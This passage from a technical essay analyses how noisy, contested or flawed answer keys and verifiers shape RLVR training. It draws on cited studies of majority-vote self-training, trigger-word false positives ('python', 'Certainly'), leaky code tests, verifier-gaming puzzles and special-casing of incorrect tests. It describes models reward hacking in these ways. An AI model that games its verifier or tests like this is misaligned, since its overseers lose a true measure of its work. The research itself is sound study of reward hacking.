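Majority voting and Dawid-Skene can choose different labels for a contested item, but both usually produce a single answer for training to reward. Keeping every vote would not solve this by itself, because even when all annotators' votes count equally toward the reward, the policy that earns the most reward gives the majority's answer every time.

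### Why the best policy always answers A

On the 6 to 4 item, suppose that one annotator drawn at random scores each answer, giving a reward of 1 for agreeing and 0 for disagreeing. If the policy answers A with probability q, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

A policy that answers A as often as the annotators do (q = 0.6) earns an average reward of 0.52, and one that always answers A earns 0.60. Average reward rises with q up to q = 1, so any mixture of the two answers earns less than always answering A. If a share s of the annotators choose A, the slope of average reward with respect to q is 2s − 1. Always answering A is therefore still the best policy when the annotators favor A by only 51 to 49, and q has no effect on average reward only when they are evenly split.

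The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model softens this result. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty:

π*(y | x) = π_start(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expected reward is 0.6 for answer A and 0.4 for B, so a policy that starts with equal probabilities for the two ends with odds of exp(0.2/β) in favor of A. With β = 0.05, the odds are about 55 to 1, so the policy answers A 98 percent of the time.

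If the answer key is fixed at A, the rewards are 1 and 0, and the odds of A become exp(1/β), or about 485 million to 1. The table compares the two kinds of reward for other splits, again with β = 0.05 and a starting policy that gives both answers equal probability.

| Annotators who choose A | Policy answers A, random annotator | Policy answers A, fixed key of A |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | over 99.9% |
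| 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 75% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With the fixed key, the final policy is the same whatever the split. With random annotators, the policy depends on the split but exaggerates it. A stronger penalty can't correct this for every item at once. Setting β to about 0.49 would make the policy answer A 60 percent of the time on the 6 to 4 item, but only 88 percent of the time on an item where all ten annotators agree. Penalties in practice can be far weaker. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used β = 0.001, at which the policy would almost never answer B if training ran long enough.

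### A fixed key and a fresh annotator in GRPO

With a fixed key of A, a group of six A responses and four B responses gets the advantages worked out earlier, +0.82 for A and −1.22 for B. If a randomly drawn annotator scores the whole group, the advantages are the same 60 percent of the time and have their signs reversed the other 40 percent. They average +0.16 for A and −0.24 for B, so the policy still moves toward A, but at a fifth of the speed.

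That factor of one fifth is again 2s − 1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, gives the same multiplier, J, for a verifier that is wrong at random 40 percent of the time. GRPO therefore treats a question that divides competent people 6 to 4 just like a question with one right answer and such a verifier.

Single updates are also noisy, because each one pushes at full strength in one direction or the other. It would take about 100 draws for the average push toward A to be two standard errors above zero. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, measured this kind of noise in models that recommend films. Their data came from Reddit, where an average of 5.3 people answered each request, usually with different titles. The existing method set the reward by comparing a list of recommendations with one person's titles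 at a time. Which person it drew accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the advantages.

Rewarding any title that anyone had named let the models reach the same quality in 25 to 53 percent of the training steps. On a separate set of questions with about 100 human answers each, this pooled reward also did better early on, but training against one person at a time caught up on the test set. This suggests that drawing one person at random mainly slows training. A list can include several people's favorites, but on the 6 to 4 item the policy has to choose between A and B. A reward for matching anyone would be 1 for every response there, so the policy would learn nothing from it under GRPO.

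Rewarding each answer with its share of the votes instead, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, removes the noise but also loses the information about how close the vote was. The standard deviation of the rewards in the group shrinks to 0.098, and dividing by it restores the advantages to +0.82 and −1.22, the same as with a fixed key. A 51 to 49 vote would give the same advantages. Li and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If 40 people answer a request, a title that only one of them named can get the same advantage as a title that all 40 named. Leaving out the division, as Dr. GRPO does, would keep the advantages smaller for close votes, but answering A every time would still be the best policy.

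The minority also loses its influence as training proceeds. Once the policy always answers A, an annotator who prefers B gives all ten responses a reward of 0. The advantages are then all zero, so the annotator's vote doesn't change the policy.

When a dataset has one annotator per item, each item's answer key is drawn only once, before training. If that key is B, every pass through the data pushes the policy toward B at full strength. If the policy generalizes across many similar items, the A and B keys partly cancel out and leave a weaker push toward A. But the policy learns whichever answer the annotator chose if it memorizes individual items.

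### When does this count as exploitation?

A policy that always answers A is optimizing the reward correctly. It is also doing the right thing if the aim is to give the one answer that most people would accept, since 60 percent of annotators agree with it, compared with an average of 52 percent if it answered A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. The reward provides no incentive to represent the split, because each response contains one answer and is scored only on whether that answer matches the label.

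The policy would lose reward by describing the disagreement. A response such as "about six in ten people would choose A" matches neither option, so a strict verifier would give it 0. To reward such a response, the reward function would have to score the stated probability with a proper scoring rule, which gives the true share the highest average score, or take the annotators' distribution into account in some other way. In *SHALA-LLM* (2026), for example, the model states a probability for each label and is rewarded for matching the annotators.

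A reward for correct answers alone also discourages a model from admitting that it doesn't know. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. On a set of factual questions, V3 left 480 unanswered and R1 left 81. R1 was also more accurate and better calibrated on the questions that both attempted, so the change was not just a greater willingness to guess. These questions had known answers, so the comparison doesn't show how either model handles contested ones.

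Whether always answering A is reward hacking depends on what the reward was meant to measure. Suppose it was meant to measure the share of a fresh panel that agrees with the policy's answer. With a fixed key of A, raising the probability of answering A from q = 0.6 to q = 1 increases the reward from 0.60 to 1.00, but expected agreement rises only from 0.52 to 0.60. The policy has become slightly better, but four fifths of the increase in reward comes from the fixed key and not from higher agreement.

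If the key lists B, the same training raises the reward from 0.40 to 1.00 while agreement falls from 0.52 to 0.40. This is reward hacking, even though the policy learned no clever strategy and the flaw is in the key.

If the policy is supposed to reflect the range of views, even scoring against a random annotator gives the wrong incentive. The reward rises from 0.52 to 0.60 as the policy moves from matching the annotators' split to differing from it by 40 points. A developer who wanted the range of views would reasonably call that exploitation, though it would be a success if the goal was the most popular answer.

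### Do reasoning models predict disagreement worse?

In a related but broader result, Ni and colleagues found that RLVR-style reasoning makes models worse at predicting disagreement among annotators. They showed models the original annotation guidelines and asked how annotators would label a text. The three tasks were detecting hate speech, recognizing emotions and choosing the more helpful of two chatbot responses.

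The 60 setups covered five model sizes, prompts with and without worked examples, and two ways of getting a prediction. They also covered three reasoning settings: RLHF models answering directly, the same models reasoning step by step, and RLVR-style models with their usual long reasoning.

One measure was the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement. Another was the average distance between the predicted and actual share of annotators who chose a label. If a model predicts 90 percent for A on the item where annotators split 6 to 4 in favor of A, the distance is 0.30.

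The clearest result came from strongly contested items, on which between a third and half of the annotators disagreed with the majority. In 50 matched comparisons, the RLVR models came closer to the annotators only 18 percent of the time. On randomly chosen items, many of which were not contested, they came closer 62 percent of the time, but they were no better at estimating which items would be divisive.

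The differences in distance were modest. Without worked examples, the average across the five datasets of contested items was 0.25 for the RLVR models, 0.21 for ordinary models reasoning step by step and 0.26 for ordinary models answering directly. With worked examples, the averages were 0.26, 0.24 and 0.24. The RLVR models did worse than ordinary models that reasoned, but not always worse than those that answered directly.

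None of these averages is good. On items where at least a third of annotators are in the minority, always predicting 50 percent would be off by at most 0.17. The models seem to have been too confident, or to have picked the wrong side, on many items where an even split was a better guess.

Ni and colleagues also read responses to 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, made different predictions. In 85 percent of cases, R1's responses focused on the guidelines and treated them as something everyone would apply the same way, while V3's responses addressed people's different backgrounds. Reasoning itself is probably not the cause, since step-by-step reasoning usually helped the ordinary models.

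This is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning does to a contested item, because the study compared finished models, which can differ in much more than their rewards. Four of the five "RLVR" models were smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and Tu and colleagues classify the two with 14 and 32 billion parameters as products of supervised fine-tuning. Only the largest comparison, between R1 and V3, involved a model that had itself been trained with this kind of reinforcement learning.

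The task was also different. A policy could always answer A and still know that four in ten people would choose B. Ni and colleagues sampled ten answers from most of the models, but these samples don't directly measure q, because the models were asked for the label most people would choose, so answering A all ten times was correct. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same contested items with different rewards, and measure both their answers and their predictions.

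### When the policy votes on its own answers

In the examples so far, the annotators split 6 to 4 no matter how the policy changes. Some training methods replace the annotators with the policy itself, so the labels can change as the policy does. *TTRL* (2025) samples 64 responses to a question that has no stored answer and treats the most common final answer as correct. Responses that match it earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised one model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 12.9 to 40.2 percent.

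Such large gains are surprising, because the majority labels were mostly wrong at the start of training. Gupta and Joshi report that only 37 percent of them were correct then, but 92 percent of the rewards were. *TR-ICRL* (2026) describes the same effect, which it calls the "lucky reward", in a method where the model reads its rewards in the prompt. On AIME 2024, only 16.56 percent of the method's labels were correct, but 71.71 percent of its rewards were.

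Suppose the right answer to a question is 7. Three of ten responses give 12, one gives 7, and the other six give six different wrong answers. The key is 12, so three responses earn an undeserved 1 and the correct response earns an undeserved 0. The remaining six earn 0, which is what they deserve, even though the key is wrong. In general, when the majority answer is wrong, the share of wrong rewards is

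p_m + p_t

where p_m is the share of responses giving the majority answer and p_t the share giving the true one. For 37 percent of labels and 92 percent of rewards to be correct, these two shares must have added up to only about 13 percent, on average, on the questions with wrong labels. The policy's answers were extremely scattered.

When a contested item has only two possible answers and is labeled with the wrong one, every reward is wrong. If the label is A, the right answer is B, and the policy answers A 60 percent of the time, then 60 percent of responses get an undeserved 1 and the other 40 percent get an undeserved 0.

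Reward accuracy can also overstate how good the rewards are for training when answers are scattered. In the example with ten responses, GRPO gives those answering 12 an advantage of +1.53 and all the others −0.65, including the correct one. Six of the ten rewards are right, but the policy still moves toward a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues tested how much undeserved rewards matter by training a model on arithmetic problems with majority votes and using the true answers to correct some of its rewards. Correcting every undeserved 1 raised the model's final accuracy from 57.6 to 96.0 percent, while correcting every undeserved 0 raised it only to 74.8 percent.

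### How the loop collapses

If the policy favors A at first, training makes A more common, and A then wins the next vote by a larger margin. He et al. show that if training penalizes drift from the previous round's policy with weight β, the best policy in each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β). Starting from 60 percent with β = 1, the probability of A would rise to 80, 92 and 97 percent in three rounds. Real training moves only part of the way to the best policy in each round.

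An answer's probability provably converges to 1 if that answer keeps winning the vote and its probability keeps rising. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same limit and calls it reward hacking when the most common answer is wrong. An illustration in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a popular wrong answer gaining a larger share of the votes each round.

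Chance can decide the first vote. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. The policy's most probable answer may be wrong, or a less probable answer may win the vote in a particular sample. If a policy answers A 60 percent of the time and B the other 40 percent, and ties are broken at random, B would win about 5 percent of votes among 64 samples and about 29 percent among eight. Drawing more samples makes these chance wins rarer, but when the most probable answer is wrong, it only makes that answer win more consistently.

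The proof doesn't explain why accuracy collapses. If every question settled on its first majority answer, the policy's accuracy would rise to that of the starting model's majority votes and stay there, but in the experiments it falls. When He and colleagues trained a small model on about 17,000 math problems, majority-vote rewards at first worked as well as rewards based on the true answers. Later the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy on other problems fell. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports a similar collapse, in which accuracy on held-out problems dropped just as the reward jumped.

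One likely reason is that the policy learns to give answers its samples can easily agree on, whatever the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example from a model trained on science questions. After 846 steps, the model was answering 0 to unrelated problems and earning full reward because all its samples agreed. In one response it worked out the correct mass of sucrose, 68.4 grams, and then gave 0 as its final answer. The majority answer had changed during training, so the proof's assumption that it stays the same no longer held. This is reward hacking, and it is far worse than settling on the majority's view.

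The amount of training data affects whether training collapses. In tests by He and colleagues, training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. In another run, nearly all the majority answers to the 32 training problems were wrong, yet the model improved on two other sets of problems. The researchers suggest that a small dataset changes the model's responses to those problems without changing its general behavior much.

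Average accuracy can hide the loss of correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which three models trained on their own majority votes lost 21.6 percent of problems and newly learned only 0.7 percent, while their average accuracy stayed flat or rose. A correct answer that the policy gives only occasionally adds little to the average, so losing it barely lowers the average.

### Would a softer reward help?

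*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that majority voting discards everything in the answer distribution except the most common answer. A softer alternative rewards each response with the share of samples that gave the same answer. If 40 percent of the samples answer 12 and 25 percent answer 7, those answers earn 0.40 and 0.25 instead of the 1 and 0 they would earn under majority voting.

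Tan and colleagues compare the two rewards by how far the resulting GRPO advantages are from those that the true answer would give. If the majority answer is right, the hard reward is perfect. If it is wrong, their theorem says that the soft reward is at least as close when

p_t ≥ p_j for every other answer j except the majority answer

The right answer must be at least the second most common. The soft reward then gives it some credit without giving more to any wrong answer except the majority one. Both rewards still train the model toward a wrong answer on balance, because the wrong majority answer earns the most.

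This condition is sufficient but, contrary to the proof, not necessary. Suppose 40 percent of samples give the wrong majority answer, 10 percent the right one, 15 percent another wrong one, and the rest are scattered over many answers. The condition fails, yet the soft reward has a correlation of −0.17 with the correct rewards, compared with −0.27 for the hard reward. The argument for necessity covers only the worst case, in which all the remaining samples give the same answer.

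On a question with only two answers, the theorem holds, but the soft reward has no benefit over the hard one. The hard rewards are 1 and 0 and the soft rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, but GRPO's scaling turns both pairs into the same advantages. The same scaling also removed the split when annotators' vote shares served as the reward.

The soft reward didn't train better models either. Tan and colleagues report that average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 25.7 percent before training to 27.1 percent with the soft reward, 33.0 percent with the hard reward and 38.9 percent with the true answers. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 54.8 percent before training to 47.1 percent with the hard reward and 31.6 percent with the soft one. A soft reward can be closer to the truth on questions where the majority is wrong and still do worse overall, because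 it is less accurate where the majority is right and the hard reward is perfectly accurate.

Outside checks have worked better. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that accepts the majority answer only if a computer verifies a proof of it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 percent on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 percent when trained on the true answers. In another study, getting correct labels for a fifth of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random.

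No proof can settle a contested question of taste or values, so the outside check would have to be new votes from people. New votes would stop the policy from drifting toward an answer that only its own samples support. But if people still split 6 to 4 in favor of A, and each response has to match one person's answer, the best policy is once again to answer A every time.

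## Which errors in an answer key a policy can exploit

If the answer key lists A when B is right, the verifier rewards responses that answer A (false positives) and withholds reward from those that answer B (false negatives). The number of errors doesn't reliably predict the damage. In one set of experiments, a verifier that rewarded half of all incorrect responses at random lowered a model's accuracy on arithmetic by about three points. Another verifier, whose only error was to reward any response containing the word "python", left the same model unable to do the task.

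### How random errors scale the learning signal

Suppose a share c of the policy's responses to a question are correct. Let FPR be the false-positive rate, meaning the chance that an incorrect response earns a reward, and FNR the false-negative rate, meaning the chance that a correct response earns none. The average reward is then

c(1 − FNR) + (1 − c)FPR = FPR + Jc, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR

GRPO compares each response with this average. On average, correct responses score J(1 − c) above it and incorrect ones score Jc below it. With a perfect verifier, those margins would be 1 − c and c, so the errors multiply the learning signal by J. On the 6 to 4 item with a random annotator, both error rates are 40 percent if A is right, so J is the factor of one fifth found earlier.

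GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes noise more harmful on hard questions. With both error rates at 20 percent, J is 0.6. The gap between the advantages of correct and incorrect responses then shrinks to 60 percent of its noise-free size if the policy is right half the time, and to 41 percent if it is right one time in ten.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how this signal affects a whole training run. If J is above zero, the share of incorrect responses falls toward zero, and noise only slows training. At J = 0.5, for example, training takes about twice as many steps. At J = 0, the policy drifts in no particular direction, and below zero, incorrect responses take over. These results assume no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a penalty, accuracy settles at a level that depends on J, so noise also lowers final accuracy.

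To test the theory, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs and reversed the unit tests' verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8 percent of the validation problems before training.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
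| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J correctly predicted whether the model would improve, stay roughly the same or collapse. Training stopped after 1,410 steps with all the noisy runs still behind, so the experiment could not show whether they would eventually catch up.

The two runs at J = 0.3 also differ, possibly because of the standard deviation. On a question that the model gets right 13 percent of the time, the gap in advantages is 1.55 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 if they are all false positives. Rad and colleagues relate the difference between the runs to their formulas for the end of training, but those formulas predict the opposite order.

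### Why a stored answer is not random noise

The derivation of J assumes that errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. Using a new annotator for each response comes close to meeting this assumption. Stored answers do not meet it, because a wrong one produces the same error every time the question comes up.

Suppose a dataset contains only questions with two possible answers, and 40 percent of its keys are wrong. J is 1 on the questions with correct keys and −1 on the others, where every wrong response earns a reward and every right one earns nothing. A policy that can learn each question separately will end up wrong on 40 percent of them. The average J over the dataset is 0.2, which implies slow progress toward the right answers. This average is a better guide if the policy can learn only general rules.

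A wrong key misleads the policy less when a question has many possible answers. Suppose the key lists 12, the right answer is 7, and one in twenty of the wrong responses gives 12. Then J, the share of right responses rewarded minus the share of wrong responses rewarded, is −0.05. If no response ever gives 12, the policy learns nothing from the question.

A key can also be incomplete. If A and B are both valid and the key lists only A, every response that gives B is a false negative, but no response earns undeserved reward. The policy learns to give A, which is correct, and stops giving B. Even a complete key might not preserve both answers, because in the theory of Rad and colleagues, GRPO with a perfect verifier still concentrates on whichever kind of correct response was most common at the start. With the incomplete key, the policy concentrates on A even if B was more common.

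*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error systematic if it depends on the question or the response. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid such errors, so their rates change during training. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. By these definitions, a wrong key is a systematic error, but its trigger is one particular answer to one particular question. The policy has much more to gain from a habit that triggers errors on many questions.

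### One habit that pays on every question

Egashira and colleagues built such triggers into a verifier for decimal arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. The models saw each problem only once, so they could not memorize individual answers. The researchers then measured single-attempt accuracy on 500 new problems, averaged over 16 samples.

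| Error in the verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rewards half of incorrect responses at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct responses at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct responses that use a common formula style | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rewards answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
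| Rewards any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Rewards any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did relatively little harm, except when the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct responses. Systematic false negatives also did little harm, because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every response in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words. Both still learned arithmetic, but later.

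Systematic false positives were much worse. With the "python" trigger, Qwen fell from 20.6 percent to 0.6 percent, a collapse that J doesn't explain. A verifier that never rejects a correct response has an FNR of zero, so J is 1 − FPR and cannot fall below zero. The theory for random errors therefore rules out collapse in this case.

The two trigger words had such different effects because the models learned different habits along with them. The model trained with "Certainly" put the word at the start of a mostly correct solution. Once nearly every response earned full reward, the model had little left to learn from, and its accuracy levelled off. The model trained with "python" wrote something that looked like code, followed by an invented output.

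Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have received from a perfect verifier. A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. They trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as its trigger. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. With "reason step by", which was in 12.8 percent of responses at the start, the model ended up repeating its prompt and accuracy fell to 2 percent. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was in only 5.9 percent of responses at the start. The phrase disappeared during training, and the model reached 89 percent accuracy.

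A trigger that the policy never produces does no harm. A small instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the verifier were perfect. Triggers that are hard to hit also do less damage. When the verifier rewarded any response within a certain range of lengths, undeserved reward usually stayed limited, unless the range was wide or close to the length the model would have settled on anyway.

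A verifier with a lower error rate can produce a less accurate model. The researchers changed the verifier that accepted nearly right answers to accept only those above the true value, or only those below it. This halved the range of wrong answers that earned reward, but the model ended up less accurate, probably because it learned to miss consistently in one direction. Annotators who share a bias could have a similar effect, even if they make fewer errors than a group whose errors go both ways.

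### Triggers that pay only some of the time

Human graders rarely reward a feature every time. Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of this inconsistency by rewarding their triggers with a fixed probability. When "python" was rewarded 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50 percent, the models did not exploit the word, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier. The harm from "Certainly" and from nearly right answers also shrank as the probability fell, but this does not show that the models stopped exploiting them.

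Expected rewards explain the result at 50 percent better than Gupta and Joshi's explanation, which is that conditional advantage was too low. Conditional advantage depends on whether responses are really correct and is the same at every payout, so it can't be the reason. At a payout of 50 percent, a wrong response containing "python" earns 0.5 on average, while a model that has learned arithmetic earns about 0.9. At 100 percent, no honest solution can earn more than the trigger. This explains where the runs ended, but not why the models ignored the word early on, when honest attempts earned only about 0.2. The word's rarity at the start may have contributed.

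Inconsistent graders can still be exploited when the ground truth is contested. The honest solution won in these experiments because a right answer always earned full reward. On the item where annotators split 6 to 4, the honest answer A earns only 0.6 on average. A feature that persuades seven in ten annotators, whatever the answer, would earn more than any honest response. Because contested items lower the reward for honesty, a trigger can be worth learning even if it works less often.

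Majority voting can turn a mild preference for length into a consistent rule, so that a policy is rewarded more often for writing longer responses. If each annotator independently has a 60 percent chance of preferring the longer response, that response is rewarded 60 percent of the time with one annotator per item, 68 percent with a majority vote of five, and 85 percent with a majority vote of 25.

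Rewarding a feature inconsistently keeps a policy from learning to exploit it only if the policy can't predict when the feature will be rewarded. If one grader likes bullet points and labels all the legal questions, bullet points are rewarded every time on legal questions, even if they are rarely rewarded elsewhere. The experiments didn't include triggers that depend on the type of question.

### Wrong answers to particular questions

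Most wrong keys share no trigger word. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studied how such keys affect training. Earlier work by Shao and colleagues had suggested that they hardly matter. Their mathematics model, trained on labels that were supposedly all wrong, came within 5 percent of the accuracy that correct labels gave.

Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong labels and found that eight were right. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the labels with these lists and checked samples by hand. They removed 16.4 percent of the data because the labels were correct. Some correct labels had been counted as wrong because the problem was ambiguous, with several valid answers of which the original key listed only one. GPT-5 Pro found such incomplete keys for 9.0 percent of the dataset.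 Other correct labels had been counted as wrong because the checking software failed to recognize the same answer in a different format.

The remaining labels were wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced itself. Training the same model on them gave accuracies 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct labels, across three sets of competition problems. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required format gave about the same accuracy as training on the wrong labels. Accuracy fell less when fewer labels were wrong, by an average of 1.5 points when a tenth of the labels were wrong.

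The model also earned about two and a half times as much reward from the wrong keys as from correct ones, because the wrong keys listed mistakes it already tended to make. It gained this undeserved reward question by question and did not learn to get new problems wrong, as a negative J on every question might suggest. But training did narrow the range of problems it could solve. With several attempts per problem, it solved fewer than before.

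Keys filled with random numbers were even worse, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. J would be close to zero here because few responses match a random number. One possible reason for the drop is that GRPO gives rare rewards very large advantages, even when a response matches by chance.

Some earlier claims of robustness are correct, but many concern a different kind of error. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues reversed the reward on 40 percent of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 percent on a standard mathematics test, compared with 75.9 percent without noise. Reversing the reward on a question rewards every wrong answer, whereas a wrong key taken from the model's own mistakes rewards a single wrong answer that the model already favors. Even with reversed rewards, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 percent, where J is still 0.4.

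Zhu and Kang also tried a method that corrects rewards for a known error rate. It did not help, even when they gave it the true rate. This is expected from a method that assumes random errors.

Their second experiment used human errors in BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases, each paired with an SQL query that should retrieve the answer. The researchers corrected 372 of 600 training items. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, once on the original items and once on the corrected set. On a test set that other people had already corrected, the models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected set.

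Zhu and Kang blame these errors partly on the ambiguity of everyday language, but they don't say how many of the 372 items were ambiguous rather than plainly wrong. One of them proposed each correction and another checked it, and they reported only two conflicts. This suggests that most of the original queries were clearly wrong, although a checker may accept a proposed reading without noticing that another was possible. The experiment therefore shows that incorrect answer keys are harmful, but it doesn't establish whether contested ones are.

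### Leaky tests that did not get worse

Persistent false positives don't always do measurable harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass all of a task's tests, and they pass every time the model writes them. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 tasks. Half the copies were rewarded for passing the original tests, and the other half for passing a larger set of about 100 tests per task. Zhang fixed the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before the data existed.

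The copies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the other group. On tasks that Zhang had flagged as leaky before training, 45.9 percent of rewarded programs failed the larger set of tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the other tasks. But on new tasks the two groups were only 0.20 points apart, and a gap of more than 0.75 points was unlikely according to the statistical analysis. The share of undeserved rewards did not grow over 400 training steps, or over 800 steps in two other models, though the test on one of those two could have missed a moderate increase.

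A likely explanation is that under GRPO, a right program and a wrong one earn the same reward when both pass, so nothing pushes the policy toward the wrong one. Only about 12 percent of the groups with a passing program contained no right one. The models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training, and Zhang found no sign that training had taught them a general trick. The models were small and the tasks short, so a stronger model might still find one.

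The larger test set was imperfect. Zhang's audit confirmed that only 47.6 percent of the apparent false positives were wrong programs. Many of the others failed because an extra test was faulty, used an input the task did not allow, or assumed a different convention for the output. Unlike a faulty test, which is a mistake, a convention that the task never states is an ambiguity.

A flaw in a verifier is more dangerous when a single shortcut exploits it on many tasks. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* describes puzzles in which a model has to find a general rule, such as "trains with red cars go east." The verifier checked only whether the output gave the right label for each train, so models trained with RLVR learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding the rule. Training with a verifier that also checked whether the output still worked on a disguised version of the puzzle eliminated the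 shortcut. The error came from the verifier's failure to check for a general rule, not from disagreement among annotators.

### Can a model learn to hack from perfect labels?

A policy can learn to hack even when the key has no errors. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes an experiment with coding problems that each included one incorrect test. A program could pass that test only by treating it as a special case, which counted as a hack. When told to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, GPT-4o-mini hacked 28 percent of the time. The researchers kept only the honest solutions, checked many of them by hand, and trained the model on the resulting 146 examples with that instruction removed from the prompt.

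After training on honest solutions, the model hacked more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before. The probable cause is the reasoning that came with those solutions, which mentioned the tests in half of the examples and included an intention to pass them in about a third. The researchers did not test this explanation by training on the code without the reasoning.

The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. For every model, though, removing the encouragement to hack during training led to more hacking than leaving it in. The models were trained with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate chosen responses, and the researchers say this is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. The result may still extend to reinforcement learning, because even a perfect key checks only the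 final answer and so also rewards whatever reasoning led to it.

### Which errors come from real ambiguity?

In their October 2026 survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi argue that most apparent conflicts disappear once the errors are sorted by type. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that it cannot exploit reduce accuracy gradually or do limited harm. Gupta and Joshi put Zhu and Kang's wrong labels and Zhang's leaky tests in this last group.

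This account fits most of the evidence, but "cannot exploit" is imprecise, because the model earned two and a half times the normal reward from wrong keys. It is more accurate to say that the model could not turn those errors into a strategy that earns reward on new questions. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

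The table sorts the faults described here by whether the question was ambiguous, which the survey does not do. The effects in the table's first and last rows are inferences, because no experiment isolated them.

| Fault in the key or tests | Source | Error | Probable effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists one of several valid answers | Ambiguity | False negatives | Settles on the listed answer |
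| Rejects a right answer because of its format | Mistake | False negatives | Learns more slowly |
| Lists a wrong answer to one question | Mistake | Both kinds | Learns that answer and loses some accuracy elsewhere |
| Checks too little | Mistake | False positives | Little harm, unless one shortcut works on many tasks |
| Resolves many ambiguous questions the same way | Ambiguity | Both kinds, if the developer meant something else | Learns the annotators' reading as a general rule |

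Mistakes can also produce exploitable errors, as the puzzle verifier shows. Weak AI judges often make similar mistakes when they score responses against a rubric. Coding tests that contradict their instructions are another example. But ambiguity is especially likely to produce errors with something in common, because annotators who share a background or guidelines tend to resolve it in the same way.

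Suppose many items in a dataset of database questions refer to sales "last year", which could mean the previous calendar year or the past twelve months. If annotators choose between the two at random, the errors partly cancel out and J is a reasonable guide to the result. If they always choose the calendar year and the developer meant the past twelve months, every such key is wrong in the same way, and the policy can use the phrase "last year" to identify exactly when the wrong reading will be rewarded. These annotators would agree perfectly, so a check for disagreement would miss the problem.

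## Coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions

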